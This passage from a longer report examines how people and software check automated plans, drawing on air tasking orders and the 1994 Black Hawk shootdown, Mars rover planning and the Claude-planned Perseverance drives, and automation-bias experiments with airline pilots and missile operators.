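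Checking flights in pairs can miss a conflict among three. Suppose a tanker can give away 60 tonnes of fuel, and three flights need 25 tonnes each. Any two can be refuelled, but all three need 75 tonnes. Software can catch this if it adds up the demand on each tanker. It cannot catch a conflict with a flight that nobody has entered, and a check made the evening before will not show that an aircraft will take off 40 minutes late.

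Reviewers could instead take a random sample of 300 missions and spend 24 minutes on each. If 5% of the missions had the same recognisable fault, the sample would almost certainly include some of them, and the reviewers could then search for the rest. But they would have a 90% chance of missing a fault that affected only one mission. They would be even more likely to miss a conflict between two missions, because both would be in the sample only about 1% of the time. Checking the tanker and escorts for each sampled mission would help, but the reviewers would then have time to sample fewer missions.

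Dividing the order by specialty, as the Gulf War planners did, lets someone who knows the aircraft review each mission. With ten specialists and 300 missions each, the average is still 2.4 minutes per mission, but an expert spends less of that time looking things up. As at the Mars rovers' final approval meeting, the review is weakest where specialties interact. The same specialist reviews both missions in only about 450,000 of the pairs, or 10%.

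If most of the order stays the same from one version to the next, reviewers can save the most time by looking only at changes, much as Hubble's planners start with the observations their software has marked. With 90 changed missions, the ten reviewers would have 80 minutes for each. About 266,000 pairs of missions would still include at least one changed mission, so software would have to check how the changes affect other missions. Reviewers would also carry over any mistake they had missed in the earlier version. An unchanged mission can also become unsafe, for example if the enemy moves a missile battery under its route.

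### Two helicopters with no flying times

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board the helicopters. All four aircraft were taking part in Operation Provide Comfort, in which an international coalition protected the Kurds and kept Iraqi aircraft out of the area. An Air Force accident board gathered testimony from 137 witnesses. The US General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, reviewed the board's work in a 1997 report, *Operation Provide Comfort*.

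The daily air tasking order gave flying times and identification codes. It listed the Black Hawk helicopters with "as required" in place of flying times because their schedule was uncertain. The F-15s were assigned to search the area with radar before any other aircraft entered. Their pilots did not know that the Black Hawks were already there.

A reviewer could have read this order line by line and found nothing wrong, because the fighters had a time and a task, and the helicopters had an accepted reason for not having a time. A program that treated "as required" as no flight would also have missed the conflict. A program that treated the helicopters as possibly airborne all day would have reported a possible conflict with every flight through the area, and people would probably have learned to ignore the warnings. To find the actual conflict, a reviewer would have had to ask the people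 who scheduled the helicopters.

The missing times were one of several problems. The crew of the AWACS, a radar aircraft that controlled flights in the area, knew about the Black Hawks. The F-15 pilots twice reported to the AWACS crew radar contacts they could not identify, but nobody told them that friendly helicopters were nearby. The Black Hawk crews were on a different radio frequency and could not hear the conversation.

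Each F-15 then made one pass to identify the helicopters by sight. The board concluded that the pilots probably could not have seen the markings at their speed, height and distance. The lead pilot mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi Hind helicopters, and his wingman could not confirm the identification but did not tell him so. The board also blamed unclear guidance from the task force and a failure to integrate the Army's helicopter flights with Air Force operations.

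GAO found that the board had left out a relevant safeguard. The written rules required pilots to report an intercept of an unidentified aircraft to a command officer aboard the AWACS, who had the authority to stop it. Officials said the rules were designed to slow such encounters so that headquarters could check the facts. This safeguard could have worked even with an incomplete air tasking order. The board's legal adviser replied that the officer already knew about the intercept, so the board had not considered the pilots' failure to report it a significant cause. The officer had testified that he was still working out a plan and did not expect the pilots to act so quickly.

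Within 24 hours of the shootdown, commanders added helicopter flight times to the daily order, so later reviewers could compare them with the fighters' times. The times alone might not have saved the Black Hawks, since the AWACS crew already knew about the flight and did not pass the information on. But they would have given the F-15 pilots a reason to expect friendly helicopters.

Flights can also be missing from an order because of how the services divide control of their aircraft. The Gulf War survey notes that Navy and Marine commanders could keep many of their aircraft for their own use, and the order might then list only those they had assigned to the air commander. The Lightning Press' *Joint Air Operations Planning*, a digest of US military doctrine, advises including targets that the services plan to attack with their own aircraft, so that the air staff can coordinate the attacks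 and avoid conflicts. A transport flight like that of the Black Hawks has no target, so the order also needs to list its time and route.

### AI in recent air operations

US forces have since used AI tools in combat. *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) reports that Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of Air Force Special Operations Command, credited one such tool with saving many aircraft during that operation. Conley said necessity had led the service to apply the machine learning tools available to it. His estimate of the tool's benefit does not show how well people checked its output, because a useful tool can save aircraft even if its users accept some bad advice.

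The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that the conflict showed how AI can speed up the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it, and that human analysts must still know when to question a machine's recommendations. The second point is advice, so it doesn't show how often analysts rejected a recommendation during the operations.

At a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026, critics warned that AI-assisted targeting may move too fast for people to authenticate the results (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Review times partly support this concern. At 2.4 minutes per option, a person would need 240 hours to read the 6,000 options that one DASH-2 program generated in an hour. But if a commander uses only 20 of those options, only those 20 need a thorough check, which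 would take 48 minutes at the same rate. The danger is greatest when forces act on most of what the software recommends, because the number of decisions to check then grows as fast as the output.

The Air Force also plans to use AI agents, which can carry out multi-step tasks. Tucker (2026) reports in *Will airmen trust AI?* that making leaders and operators comfortable with agents will require new doctrine, training and permissions. Permissions directly affect review. If an agent may only propose a new tanker for a delayed flight, someone must still approve the change, but if it may also reassign the tanker, staff can at most veto it.

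## Simulation and rule checking alongside human review

A reviewer with two or three minutes for each mission in an air tasking order relies on software to check most of the details beforehand. Software can run several checks, and a plan that passes one can fail another. It can verify that a plan meets its stated constraints, predict whether the vehicle will run short of energy or memory, and look for errors in the final commands.

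### A valid plan that drains the battery

The invented rover described earlier has to photograph a rock and drive for an hour before a relay pass at noon. Doing the two tasks in either order satisfied its timing rules, but those rules did not cover battery charge.

Forward simulation fills this gap. The program starts from the battery's expected charge and works through the plan in small steps of time. For a step of length Δ, it calculates

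*E*(new) = *E*(old) + (*S* − *L*) × Δ

where *S* is the power from the solar panels and *L* is the power the rover uses. It caps the result at the battery's capacity and compares it with the permitted minimum.

Suppose the battery holds 200 watt-hours at 9:00 and must not fall below 130. The panels supply 40 watts until 10:00, 70 watts until 11:00 and 100 watts until noon. The rover uses 40 watts whenever it is awake, 48 more while it heats the camera and 100 more while it drives. In the two plans that take the picture first, heating starts at 9:45.

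| | Drive at 9:00, then picture | Picture, then drive at 10:15 | Picture, then drive at 11:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing rules | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Battery at 10:00 (watt-hours) | 100 | 188 | 188 |
| Battery at 11:00 | 110 | 135 | 210 |
| Battery at 12:00 | 170 | 170 | 170 |
| Lowest level | 92.5 at 10:25 | 125 at 11:15 | 170 at 12:00 |
| Energy simulation | Fail | Fail | Pass |

All three plans use the same amount of energy and end at the same battery level, so a check of the net energy over the morning would pass them all. The late drive keeps the battery fullest because the panels have more time to charge it first. But if that drive runs a minute over, the rover will still be moving when the relay pass begins. Starting at 10:30 leaves half an hour to spare, and the battery falls no lower than 140 watt-hours.

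The simulation's accuracy depends on its forecasts. Barrett and colleagues explain that dust in the Martian air made the solar energy uncertain, and that nobody knew how much data a relay pass would carry until the data reached Earth. With 10% less sunlight, the 10:30 drive would take the battery down to 124 watt-hours, below the limit. A drive at 10:45 would keep it above 136 watt-hours, with 15 minutes to spare. Software can calculate these figures, but a person has to decide how much dust to allow for.

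### Why MAPGEN simulated one schedule at a time

MAPGEN would have stored the picture-first order as a flexible plan in which the drive could start at any time from 10:15 to 11:00. In this example, each minute of delay raises the battery's lowest level by one watt-hour. The plan fails the battery check if the drive starts before 10:20 and passes otherwise, so there is no single result for the flexible plan as a whole.

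The simple temporal network could not track the battery's level, because each of its constraints limits only the time between two points, and the battery's level depends on the time of day and on everything the rover has done so far. Moving an activity could also change the other loads, because MAPGEN had to work out when the rover's computer needed to be on and add heating activities. For example, moving an observation to a quiet part of the morning might keep the computer on for longer.

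A program that assumes the worst time for every activity would reject this plan, even though most of its schedules work. A program that assumes the best times would accept the plan, but the rover might still run low. Simulating every schedule is impractical for a realistic plan, since ten activities with 20 possible start times each allow about ten trillion combinations.

MAPGEN therefore sent a single schedule with fixed times to the simulation, which returned graphs of the resources over the sol. If the battery dipped too low, the operator changed the plan as little as possible, usually by shortening or deleting an observation, and checked the new graphs. The energy forecast applied only to those exact times, so if someone at the approval meeting asked to move a drive by ten minutes, the plan needed a new forecast even if the move broke no timing rule.

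### Checking the final commands

Checking the activity plan could not have covered every instruction in the rovers' command sequences. Barrett and colleagues write that staff annotated the plan by hand to add commands for problems that MAPGEN did not model. The sequences also included housekeeping commands that the planner did not track, and the mission added more of these as the rovers aged.

The batch simulation of the merged sequences could catch errors in these additions. Suppose an engineer adds a two-minute housekeeping routine at 10:14, and a flight rule forbids this routine while the camera is in use. The activity plan schedules a picture from 10:10 to 10:15. It passed every check because it didn't include the routine, but the batch simulation finds the overlap.

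When the simulation reported a violation, the team either waived the rule or made a final edit and ran the simulation again. In this example, moving the routine to 10:15 would get it clear of the camera but put it at the start of the drive, where another rule might forbid it. The team had to account for every violation before the sequence was ready to send.

Barrett and colleagues say violations at this stage are rare but don't give a count. Few may have been reported because earlier reviews had caught most of the errors, or because the rules didn't cover some of the errors that remained.

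### A second program with the same model

An independent plan validator is a program that goes through a finished plan step by step and tests every condition. A well-known example is VAL, which planning researchers have used to check entries in their competitions. A validator doesn't have to search for a plan, so it can be much simpler than a planner, with fewer chances for programming mistakes. If a programming error lets the planner schedule the drive during the heating, the validator will report the overlap.

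This protects against mistakes in the planner's reasoning, but a validator that uses the same domain model will miss whatever the model omits. If the model doesn't include where the rock is visible from, both programs will accept the plan to drive away first.

For example, suppose programming errors spoil one plan in 100, and the validator misses one in 100 of those. Only one plan in 10,000 gets through with such an error. But suppose a rule missing from the model that the planner and validator share also spoils one plan in 50. The validator passes all of those plans. Adding the validator therefore reduces the share of bad plans from about 3% to about 2%, and a third program with the same model would hardly reduce it further.

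Perseverance has a check with the same strength and weakness. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes software that finds the rover's position by matching its pictures to a map made from orbit. The software runs on a commercial processor whose memory has at least 46 unreliable bits, so the rover repeats the calculation and accepts a position only if two answers agree, normally to within 10 centimetres. On 2 February 2026, the first attempt failed because of a memory error and the next two gave identical answers, so the rover accepted the result. Repeating the calculation defends well against random memory errors, but it would not expose an error in the map, because every run uses the same map.

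A checker is more useful when it draws on different information from the planner. For example, a second team could write the checker's rules from the original flight-rule documents without looking at the planner's model. The energy simulation helps in a similar way because it includes sunlight and battery charge, which the timing rules leave out.

Engineers can also check the domain model itself. Software can find an activity that no plan could ever include, or two rules that contradict each other. Checking whether the model is accurate requires outside evidence, such as old plans that worked. If the model rejects one of these plans, either the model is too strict or the plan was risky and happened to succeed.

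Perseverance's driving limits proved too strict. According to Maimone and colleagues, the rover landed with a rule barring its automatic navigation system, AutoNav, from climbing slopes steeper than 16 degrees. Engineers had based this limit on the worst performance of a test version of Curiosity in pure sand. The limit allowed nearly all the driving on the crater floor for three years, but steeper slopes and denser rocks made AutoNav unusable for two months in spring 2024. A team revised the limits after running many simulations with randomly varied conditions.

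That autumn, the team made the opposite mistake. They planned a route up a slope of 15 to 20 degrees and expected an easy climb because the ground looked like terrain that Perseverance and Curiosity had already crossed. The ground was much looser than they expected, and the wheels slipped so badly that many of the drives stopped early. A simulation that assumed familiar soil would also have predicted an easy climb. The rover planners eventually noticed rocks showing through on the northern side of the hill, guessed that the ground there might be less slippery, and got the rover to the top that way.

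The rover's checks limited the damage by stopping it when it slipped too much, but they can also raise false alarms. A few weeks later, Perseverance crossed ground so featureless that its cameras could not measure its progress, and two drives stopped for this reason. For the next drive, the planners switched off the usual response and required a successful measurement only once every 20 metres. They knew from the rover's design that it could still free itself after spinning its wheels in place for that distance. The firm ground also made getting stuck unlikely. The automatic check had correctly detected that measurements were missing, but people had to judge whether the rover was in danger.

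### Two drives planned by Claude

In December 2025, JPL tested whether a general-purpose AI model could plan routes for Perseverance. Rover planners normally study the terrain and mark a line of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. The rover's navigation software, AutoNav, can steer around obstacles between waypoints, but it has only the rover's view of the ground and cannot plan far ahead. For drives on 8 and 10 December, Anthropic's Claude models chose the waypoints instead.

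According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), the AI worked mainly from high-resolution Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter images and slope data from digital elevation models. It identified bedrock, boulder fields, sand ripples and other features, then produced a continuous path with waypoints.

According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, JPL engineers first gave Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, data and experience from years of driving the rover. The model built the path from ten-metre segments, criticised its own work and revised the waypoints. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a format that dates from the Mars Exploration Rovers.

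Its self-criticism could catch a segment that ran too close to a boulder visible in the orbital image. The engineers still needed other checks because self-criticism could not add information that the image lacked.

They ran the commands through a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables. JPL says this was to ensure the commands were fully compatible with the rover's flight software. According to Anthropic, the simulation also checked the rover's projected positions and predicted hazards along the route, and the mission uses the same simulation every day. The check was detailed, but the number of variables doesn't measure how well the simulated ground matched Mars. If a terrain map leaves out a patch of soft sand, the virtual rover can drive across that spot with every variable within its limits.

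The engineers then reviewed the route and made what Anthropic calls minor changes. Anthropic describes one of them, in a narrow corridor with sand ripples on either side. Ground-level images, which Claude had not seen, showed the ripples more clearly than the orbital images did, and the drivers split the route more precisely there than Claude had.

This was worth correcting because sand can end a mission. Spirit drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out. Soft sand can be almost flat, so AutoNav might not have prevented a mistake. Its standard mode avoids obstacles whose shape it can detect and zones that rover planners have marked in advance. Neither JPL nor Anthropic reports what would have happened on the original route, so it is unclear whether the drivers prevented an accident or just made a safe route safer.

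The drivers' edit also qualifies two of JPL's statements. JPL says that the AI used the same imagery and data as human planners, but the drivers had ground-level pictures that the model did not. JPL also describes the route as created without the input of human route planners. That may fairly describe the first draft, but the drivers changed the route before Perseverance followed it.

Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres two days later. Both drives depended on Claude's waypoints, the drivers' edits and the rover's own steering with AutoNav. An animation in JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows the paths that the rover evaluated on the second drive, and rover planners use such animations to see why it chose one over another. JPL and Anthropic don't separate the effects of the waypoints, edits and AutoNav, and they don't give a human-planned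 route over the same ground for comparison.

Two successful drives are also far too few to estimate an error rate. A method that failed on one drive in four would get through two drives without a failure 56% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below 1% would take about 300 consecutive drives without a failure. Even then, that rate would apply to the whole process, including human review. To judge the AI's own routes, JPL would also have to count the changes that drivers made and determine which ones prevented failures.

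Both detailed accounts come from organisations that took part and had reason to present the test as a success. *NASA's Perseverance Mars rover completes its 1st drive planned by AI* (Kuthunur, 2026) relies on NASA's statement, so it does not independently confirm them. Maimone and colleagues cover the rover's operations until 21 December 2025 but do not discuss these two drives. Anthropic's mention of the ripples is still fairly credible, because a company has little reason to invent a correction to its own product's work.

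According to Anthropic, the engineers estimate that using Claude in this way will halve the time needed to plan a route. Anthropic doesn't give the number of hours or say whether the estimate includes review. If drawing a route takes two hours and reviewing it takes one, halving only the drawing time cuts the total by a third. The saving would disappear if reviewers needed an extra hour to understand a route they hadn't drawn.

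Longer drives would make review time more important. Vandi Verma, a roboticist at JPL, hopes that generative AI and other tools will help rovers drive a kilometre or more with less work for operators. In an earlier NASA post about drives planned for three sols at once, Verma wrote that planners had to create and evaluate three times as many path segments. They also had to fit the longer command writing and review into a single planning day. An AI model can draw the extra segments quickly, but somebody still has to check them. On a kilometre-long route, the drivers would probably have no clear ground-level pictures of the far end, so they could not make the comparison that revealed the ripples.

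It is unclear whether JPL has used Claude for more drives since then. Perseverance reached marathon distance on 14 June 2026, and *Perseverance has driven a marathon across Mars* (Brown, 2026) mentions only the two December demonstrations. The planner that Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026) describe in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* is separate software that makes scheduling decisions on board the rover. JPL may have planned other drives with AI without announcing them, since a repeat would attract less attention.

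## Constraints missing from the planner's model

A program is brittle if it works well in the situations its designers expected and badly in others. An automated planner can be brittle even if its search has no errors, because it tests each plan only against its own domain model.

Suppose the camera heater on the hypothetical rover degrades and needs 40 minutes instead of 25 to warm the camera, but the planner's model still uses 25. The planner schedules heating from 9:45 to 10:10 and the picture at 10:10, and reports no violations, just as it did when the heater was new. The picture fails because the camera is too cold.

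*Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997) gives four causes of brittleness. Designers may fail to foresee a situation, deliberately simplify the task to save time or money, misjudge how the program will behave, or implement the design incorrectly. The usual safeguard is to have a person make the final decision, but this works only if that person notices what the model lacks.

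### Facts, preferences, old rules and forecasts

Sometimes the planner lacks a fact about the world, such as the sand ripples that Claude could not see clearly from orbit or the cloudy weather that software could overlook in DASH-2. Cummings and Guerlain describe the same problem in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool* for the Tactical Tomahawk, a US Navy missile that operators can redirect in flight. With up to 128 missiles in one strike, a program is much better than a person at finding those with enough fuel and the right warhead. But it may lack the information that one missile's communications are failing, or that an intelligence agency expects another target to appear soon, in which case its best choice for the first target could leave no suitable missile for the second.

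Planners' models also omit preferences that nobody has stated, which were one reason rover operators avoided MAPGEN's "plan everything" command. For *Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up*, Chan, Argueta and colleagues (2021) interviewed ten people who had worked on Curiosity, six of whom had also worked on Perseverance. They found that scientists and engineers worked out what they wanted from a plan gradually, through many rounds of discussion. Some coordinating roles appeared only months after operations began, when the need for them became clear. One interviewee described putting a lot of thought into translating the scientists' intentions for the engineers. Preferences that people discover while discussing a plan cannot be entered in the model beforehand.

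Rules can also outlast the conditions that justified them. When storms block the usual air routes over the United States, traffic managers often send flights on prearranged detours. Bilimoria, Hayashi and Sheth report in *Human-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Dynamic Multi-Flight Common Route Advisories* that large detours sometimes stay in force for hours even though the weather has changed significantly. In one of their examples, a storm had moved north and nine flights could have saved a total of 53 minutes. A planner that still treated the detour as a hard constraint would have produced valid plans that wasted this time.

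A planner can also treat a forecast as certain. Spirit and Opportunity's relay passes were predictable months ahead, but Barrett and colleagues explain that the orbiter missions and the antenna network on Earth could shorten or cancel a pass at any time. If a plan relies on a 15-minute pass to clear the rover's memory for the next morning's images, and the pass shrinks to ten minutes, about a third of the data stays on board and some of the new images may not fit. To prevent this, either the planner needs to account for a range of possible pass lengths or a person has to leave some memory free.

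### Commands added by hand and rules set aside

As Spirit and Opportunity aged, gusts of wind cleaned their solar panels and a joint in one rover's robot arm froze. Staff dealt with changes like these partly by manually adding commands to MAPGEN's plans.

Barrett and colleagues saw these additions as a strength, because staff could revise them as the rovers changed and still get consistent sequences. Revising the domain model would probably have taken longer, since a mistake in it could affect every later plan. But the planner could not reserve time or energy for commands that were missing from its model. For example, if eight observations each needed two extra minutes of housekeeping, staff would have had to find 16 minutes that the plan had not set aside. Staff therefore routinely edited plans, even when MAPGEN's plan satisfied every rule in its model.

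Staff also sometimes waived a flight rule that was in the model. According to Barrett and colleagues, they could do this only formally and under limited conditions, such as when engineers showed that the rule did not apply in the circumstances, or when the spacecraft was already in danger and breaking the rule might reduce the risk.

Suppose a rule forbids driving when the battery is below 130 watt-hours, and a rover is parked in shade with 125 watt-hours left. Engineers might decide that a short drive into the sun is safer than staying, but a planner that enforces the rule would remove that drive, and the rover would keep losing power. Barrett and colleagues warn that planning software may be much less useful if it does not allow such exceptions, with appropriate safeguards.

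Aviation has similar exceptions. Smith, McCoy and colleagues explain in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning* that 33,000 feet was an eastbound altitude over the continental United States, but controllers might let a westbound aircraft use it if there was no eastbound traffic. A planner that had the rule but not the exception would never suggest that altitude for a westbound flight. The pilot would see a safe, valid plan at another altitude, with no sign that a better one might be available.

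### Editing generated air routes

Bilimoria and colleagues tested NASA's rerouting tool, and their results indicate how much editing can improve generated plans. The tool looked for groups of flights on outdated detours and suggested a shorter common route. It accounted for predicted storms and wind, but not for complications such as local traffic restrictions or unusual paths through individual controllers' airspace.

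In March 2017, four former traffic managers from the Houston control centre each reviewed 30 suggestions based on real traffic and weather. They rated each suggestion from 1 to 7, edited it if necessary and rated the edited version. They gave 37% of the 120 suggestions an acceptable rating, defined as 5 or more, before editing and 81% after editing.

The experts rated some routes into Dallas–Fort Worth particularly low. A line of storms blocked the approach from the southeast, and the tool sent arriving flights around it. The experts objected that the arrivals would cross the stream of southbound departures, make a large turn at the boundary between two control centres, and leave controllers less distance in which to put them in order. The routes met the tool's own standards because they avoided the storms and saved time.

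Bilimoria and colleagues saw the results as a good case for combining people and software. The experts reported an average workload of 1.1 on a scale from 0 to 10, but they had no time limit. They also rated their own edits, so another manager might have accepted fewer than 81%. Because they had come to evaluate the tool, they probably looked harder for faults than they would on an ordinary day. The researchers had no list of the faults in each route, so they could not measure how many the experts missed.

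### A gap between two Texas storms

Researchers can measure what reviewers miss by giving them a suggestion known to be poor. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (1994), Layton, Smith and McCoy did this with 30 pilots from eight major airlines, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Each pilot trained on one of three versions of a flight-planning program, then decided how to reroute four flights around storms.

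With the most basic version, pilots drew routes on a map by clicking one waypoint after another, and the computer calculated the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes. The second version also let them ask the computer for the shortest route within chosen limits on rain and turbulence. The third version had both functions but displayed a suggested route as soon as the case began. The researchers randomly assigned ten pilots to each version.

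The poor suggestion came in the third case, a flight from Cheyenne, Wyoming, to San Antonio, Texas. Storms up to 43,000 feet stood in the way, and the aircraft could climb no higher than 33,000. The computer searched for a route with no rain or turbulence and found one to the east, through a gap between two severe storms. Summer storms in Texas can grow quickly, so the gap might have closed. The computer did not account for this because it treated the forecast as certain. If a pilot allowed light rain and turbulence, the computer found a better route to the west.

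| Flight | Choice counted | Drew own routes | Could ask for a route | Saw a route automatically |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Portland–Northbrook | The computer's route north of the storm | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 2. Oakland–Joliet | The faster way round, to the north | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 3. Cheyenne–San Antonio | The poor eastern route | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| 4. Albuquerque–New Orleans | The slightly faster way round, to the north | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

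Suggestions helped on the second flight. A route south of the storm looked attractive because the storm was smaller there, but that route had headwinds. The four pilots who drew southern routes used about 3% more fuel and arrived about eight minutes later than they would have by going north. Three of the pilots who drew their own routes had not looked at the wind map.

On the third flight, four of the ten pilots who were automatically shown the eastern route chose it, compared with one of the ten who had to draw their own. Smith and colleagues correctly describe this as a fourfold increase, but only five pilots chose the route in total. If the two versions had worked equally well, chance would have split those five at least this unevenly about 30% of the time. The first flight gives stronger evidence that suggestions influence people, since 18 of the 20 pilots with access to suggestions chose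 the computer's route, compared with two of the other ten. But all the routes chosen on that flight were reasonable, so it doesn't show that the influence was harmful.

The pilots also flew the four cases in the same order. Those who were shown suggestions automatically had seen two good ones before the poor one, which may have increased their trust in the computer. This order is realistic, because a useful planner is right most of the time, but the experiment cannot show how pilots would have treated a poor suggestion on their first flight.

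### Why the pilots accepted it

Automation bias is a tendency to trust a computer's answer even when other information contradicts it. Nine of the ten pilots who were automatically shown the eastern route also worked out a different kind of route in detail, more than in either of the other groups, which suggests that they didn't simply accept the eastern route without checking it. Layton and colleagues therefore considered "overreliance" too shallow an explanation.

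Several pilots noted the eastern route suggested by the computer, then produced a western one. They rejected the western route only because they saw moderate turbulence at some altitudes on its last third. Finding no other option, they went back to the computer's suggestion without seriously considering whether the storms beside it might grow. One of them said afterwards that he would have preferred to go west. A pilot using another version of the program found a similar problem on his western route but simply raised the altitude of that part of the flight.

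These pilots looked for a fault in the western route and found one, but they did not examine the eastern route as closely. They might have decided differently if they had compared the two routes on every important point, including what would happen if the forecast was wrong.

On the first flight, the way pilots used the program also affected what they noticed. Those who drew their own routes had to choose the next waypoint just as the flight was passing the storm, so they zoomed in on the map and saw that one choice went close to the forecast storm. Some then asked what would happen if the storm moved further north, and most of the group chose a route farther from it. Most pilots with a suggested route checked it on the national map and did not examine the turn near the storm closely. Layton and colleagues admit that they had not predicted this difference, because they too had not thought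 enough about the uncertainty in the forecast.

But drawing a route did not always prevent the poor choice. On the third flight, one pilot reached the same eastern route by choosing whichever next leg looked clearer, one waypoint at a time. He never compared the whole route with a western one. Afterwards he, too, said the western route was clearly better.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who help plan and monitor flights from the ground. *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* describes the repeat as identical. Smith, McCoy and Layton concluded from both groups' data that a computer's suggestion early in a person's own evaluation can change how that person assesses the situation and compares the alternatives. A poor suggestion can strongly influence the person to make a poor decision.

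### Suggestions for redirecting missiles

Cummings and Guerlain tested suggestions for the Tactical Tomahawk before the Navy had any operators for it. The 64 participants were engineering students who had passed a quiz after about an hour and a half of training. Each student completed two trials with a printed table of information about the missiles. In one version, the students had to use the data alone to work out which missile to redirect. The other version also marked suggested solutions with icons. The researchers compared how quickly and accurately the students decided.

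They concluded that more automation did not necessarily improve performance and could cause automation bias. The design for the missile's controls therefore automated the final choice as little as possible. The computer could still search for missiles with enough fuel and the right warhead, because this search follows fixed rules and leaves the operator to compare the candidates.

This evidence applies less directly to experienced staff than the pilots' results do, since the students had no professional knowledge to check a suggestion against. But it supports a similar explanation. If a program recommends one missile, an operator can approve it without comparing the fuel, position and condition of the others, and so may not know enough to recognise a bad recommendation, even with the authority to reject it.

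### What helps people notice an omission

A reviewer needs information that the planner did not use. The Houston experts, for example, knew where departing aircraft would cross the suggested routes. Reviewers also need to look at this information and use it correctly. Every pilot in the flight-planning experiment could display the winds, but some did not, and some did not know how to read the wind charts. Others planned the first part of a flight from the forecast map when they should have used the current weather.

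Reviewers probably also do better if they form a view before seeing the computer's answer, because they then have something to compare it with. The pilots' results are consistent with this but do not test it directly, because the pilots who drew their own routes never received a suggestion from the computer. A direct test would need another group who drew a route first and then saw the computer's. Those pilots might still abandon a good route of their own for a poor one from the computer.

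Checking a plan independently takes work, so reviewers need time to do it. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), a study of how pilots choose another airport when they cannot reach their destination, describes their existing tools as often cumbersome. People are more tempted to accept a ready-made answer if checking it means using several awkward tools. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues expected people planning missile strikes to rely more on automation when they were short of time. Participants did use it significantly more often, but their problem-solving strategies did not change significantly. Using a program more often therefore does not necessarily mean thinking less about the problem.

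The evidence on expertise is mixed. Layton and colleagues found no apparent link between pilots' performance and the amount or type of their flying experience, but all the pilots were highly experienced, so the study cannot show how novices would have compared. In a case study of Airbus and Boeing, CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* concludes that a system's interface contributes to automation bias even in highly trained users such as pilots. Expertise probably helps most when it covers the specific constraint that the model leaves out. A pilot with 9,000 hours may know a lot about turbulence but not which departure routes near Dallas a suggestion would disrupt.

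Layton and colleagues proposed having the computer show the best route on each side of a storm, so that pilots would have to compare them. It could also warn pilots when a route passed too close to a developing storm. The warning would help only with a danger that designers had foreseen, while comparing routes might lead pilots to notice others. But the researchers cautioned that pilots might concentrate on the routes shown and miss a better one. A display can also show the limits on where an aircraft can fly, rather than a finished route. *Human-automation interaction for helicopter flight* (Friesen, Borst and colleagues, 2022) compared a display of this kind with one that suggested a single path.

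### The cost of rejecting good plans

People can also reject a good plan for a poor reason, or replace it with something worse. On the flight to San Antonio, one of the pilots who drew their own routes avoided the gap between the storms by flying east around the whole storm system, which used 24% more fuel than the more reasonable western route. A reviewer who rejects a faulty plan still needs a good replacement, and software can help find one.

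On the fourth flight, from Albuquerque to New Orleans, the computer suggested passing north of an isolated storm near Dallas because that was quicker. Pilots normally pass upwind of a thunderstorm, which in this case meant going south. The southern route took three minutes longer and used 368 pounds (167 kg) more fuel, an increase of about 2%. Of the ten pilots who were automatically shown the northern route, seven accepted it, two went south and one kept the original route at a higher altitude.

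The two who went south were not clearly wrong. The storm was moving slowly northeast, and storms like this one can change quickly. A third of the pilots thought the southern route's extra safety outweighed its disadvantages. Layton and colleagues write that there was no objective way to decide who was right, since people differed in their preferences and in how they expected the weather to develop. An override is clearly harmful only if the replacement plan is worse by the standards of the people responsible for the flight.

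Even justified caution can add flying time and use more fuel, however. Suppose an airline receives 1,000 suggested routes, ten of which are poor. Its pilots reject poor routes as often as the pilots on the third flight did, and replace good ones with slower routes as often as those on the fourth. They avoid six poor routes and accept four. They also replace 198 good routes, which adds almost ten hours of flying time and uses an extra 33 tonnes of fuel.

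| | Poor suggestions | Good suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Number received | 10 | 990 |
| Pilots' response | Reject 6, accept 4 | Replace 198 with a slower route |
| Result | 6 poor routes avoided | 594 minutes and 33 tonnes of fuel lost |

The overrides burn about 5.5 tonnes of extra fuel for each poor route avoided. That would be worthwhile if a poor route put the aircraft in serious danger, but not if it meant only a few minutes of turbulence. The totals are only illustrative because the rates come from ten pilots and two flights, but they show how a little extra fuel per override can add up when most suggestions are good.

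In a six-month trial that began in mid-2020, Alaska Airlines dispatchers accepted 32% of the routes suggested by a program called Flyways, according to Aerospace America. The airline still licensed the software for several years. The other 68% could include routes with real faults, good routes that dispatchers distrusted, and small improvements that were not worth the trouble. To tell these apart, the airline would have to record why dispatchers rejected each route and compare the rejected route's predicted time and fuel use with those of the route the aircraft actually flew.

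## Mission errors that passed review

Most of the documented errors that got past reviewers in space missions were in commands that people had written. These errors show the limits of review, but not how often automated planners produce bad plans. They are still relevant to generated plans, because engineers also have to turn those plans into commands and check the commands before transmission.

### Command file errors at JPL

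JPL sends instructions to its spacecraft in command files. *Managing the Risk of Command File Errors* (Meshkat and Bryant, 2013) gives the laboratory's definition of a command file error as a mistake in a file that staff sent, a mistake in developing or delivering a file, or a failure to send a file that the spacecraft should have received. The definition includes errors that do no harm.

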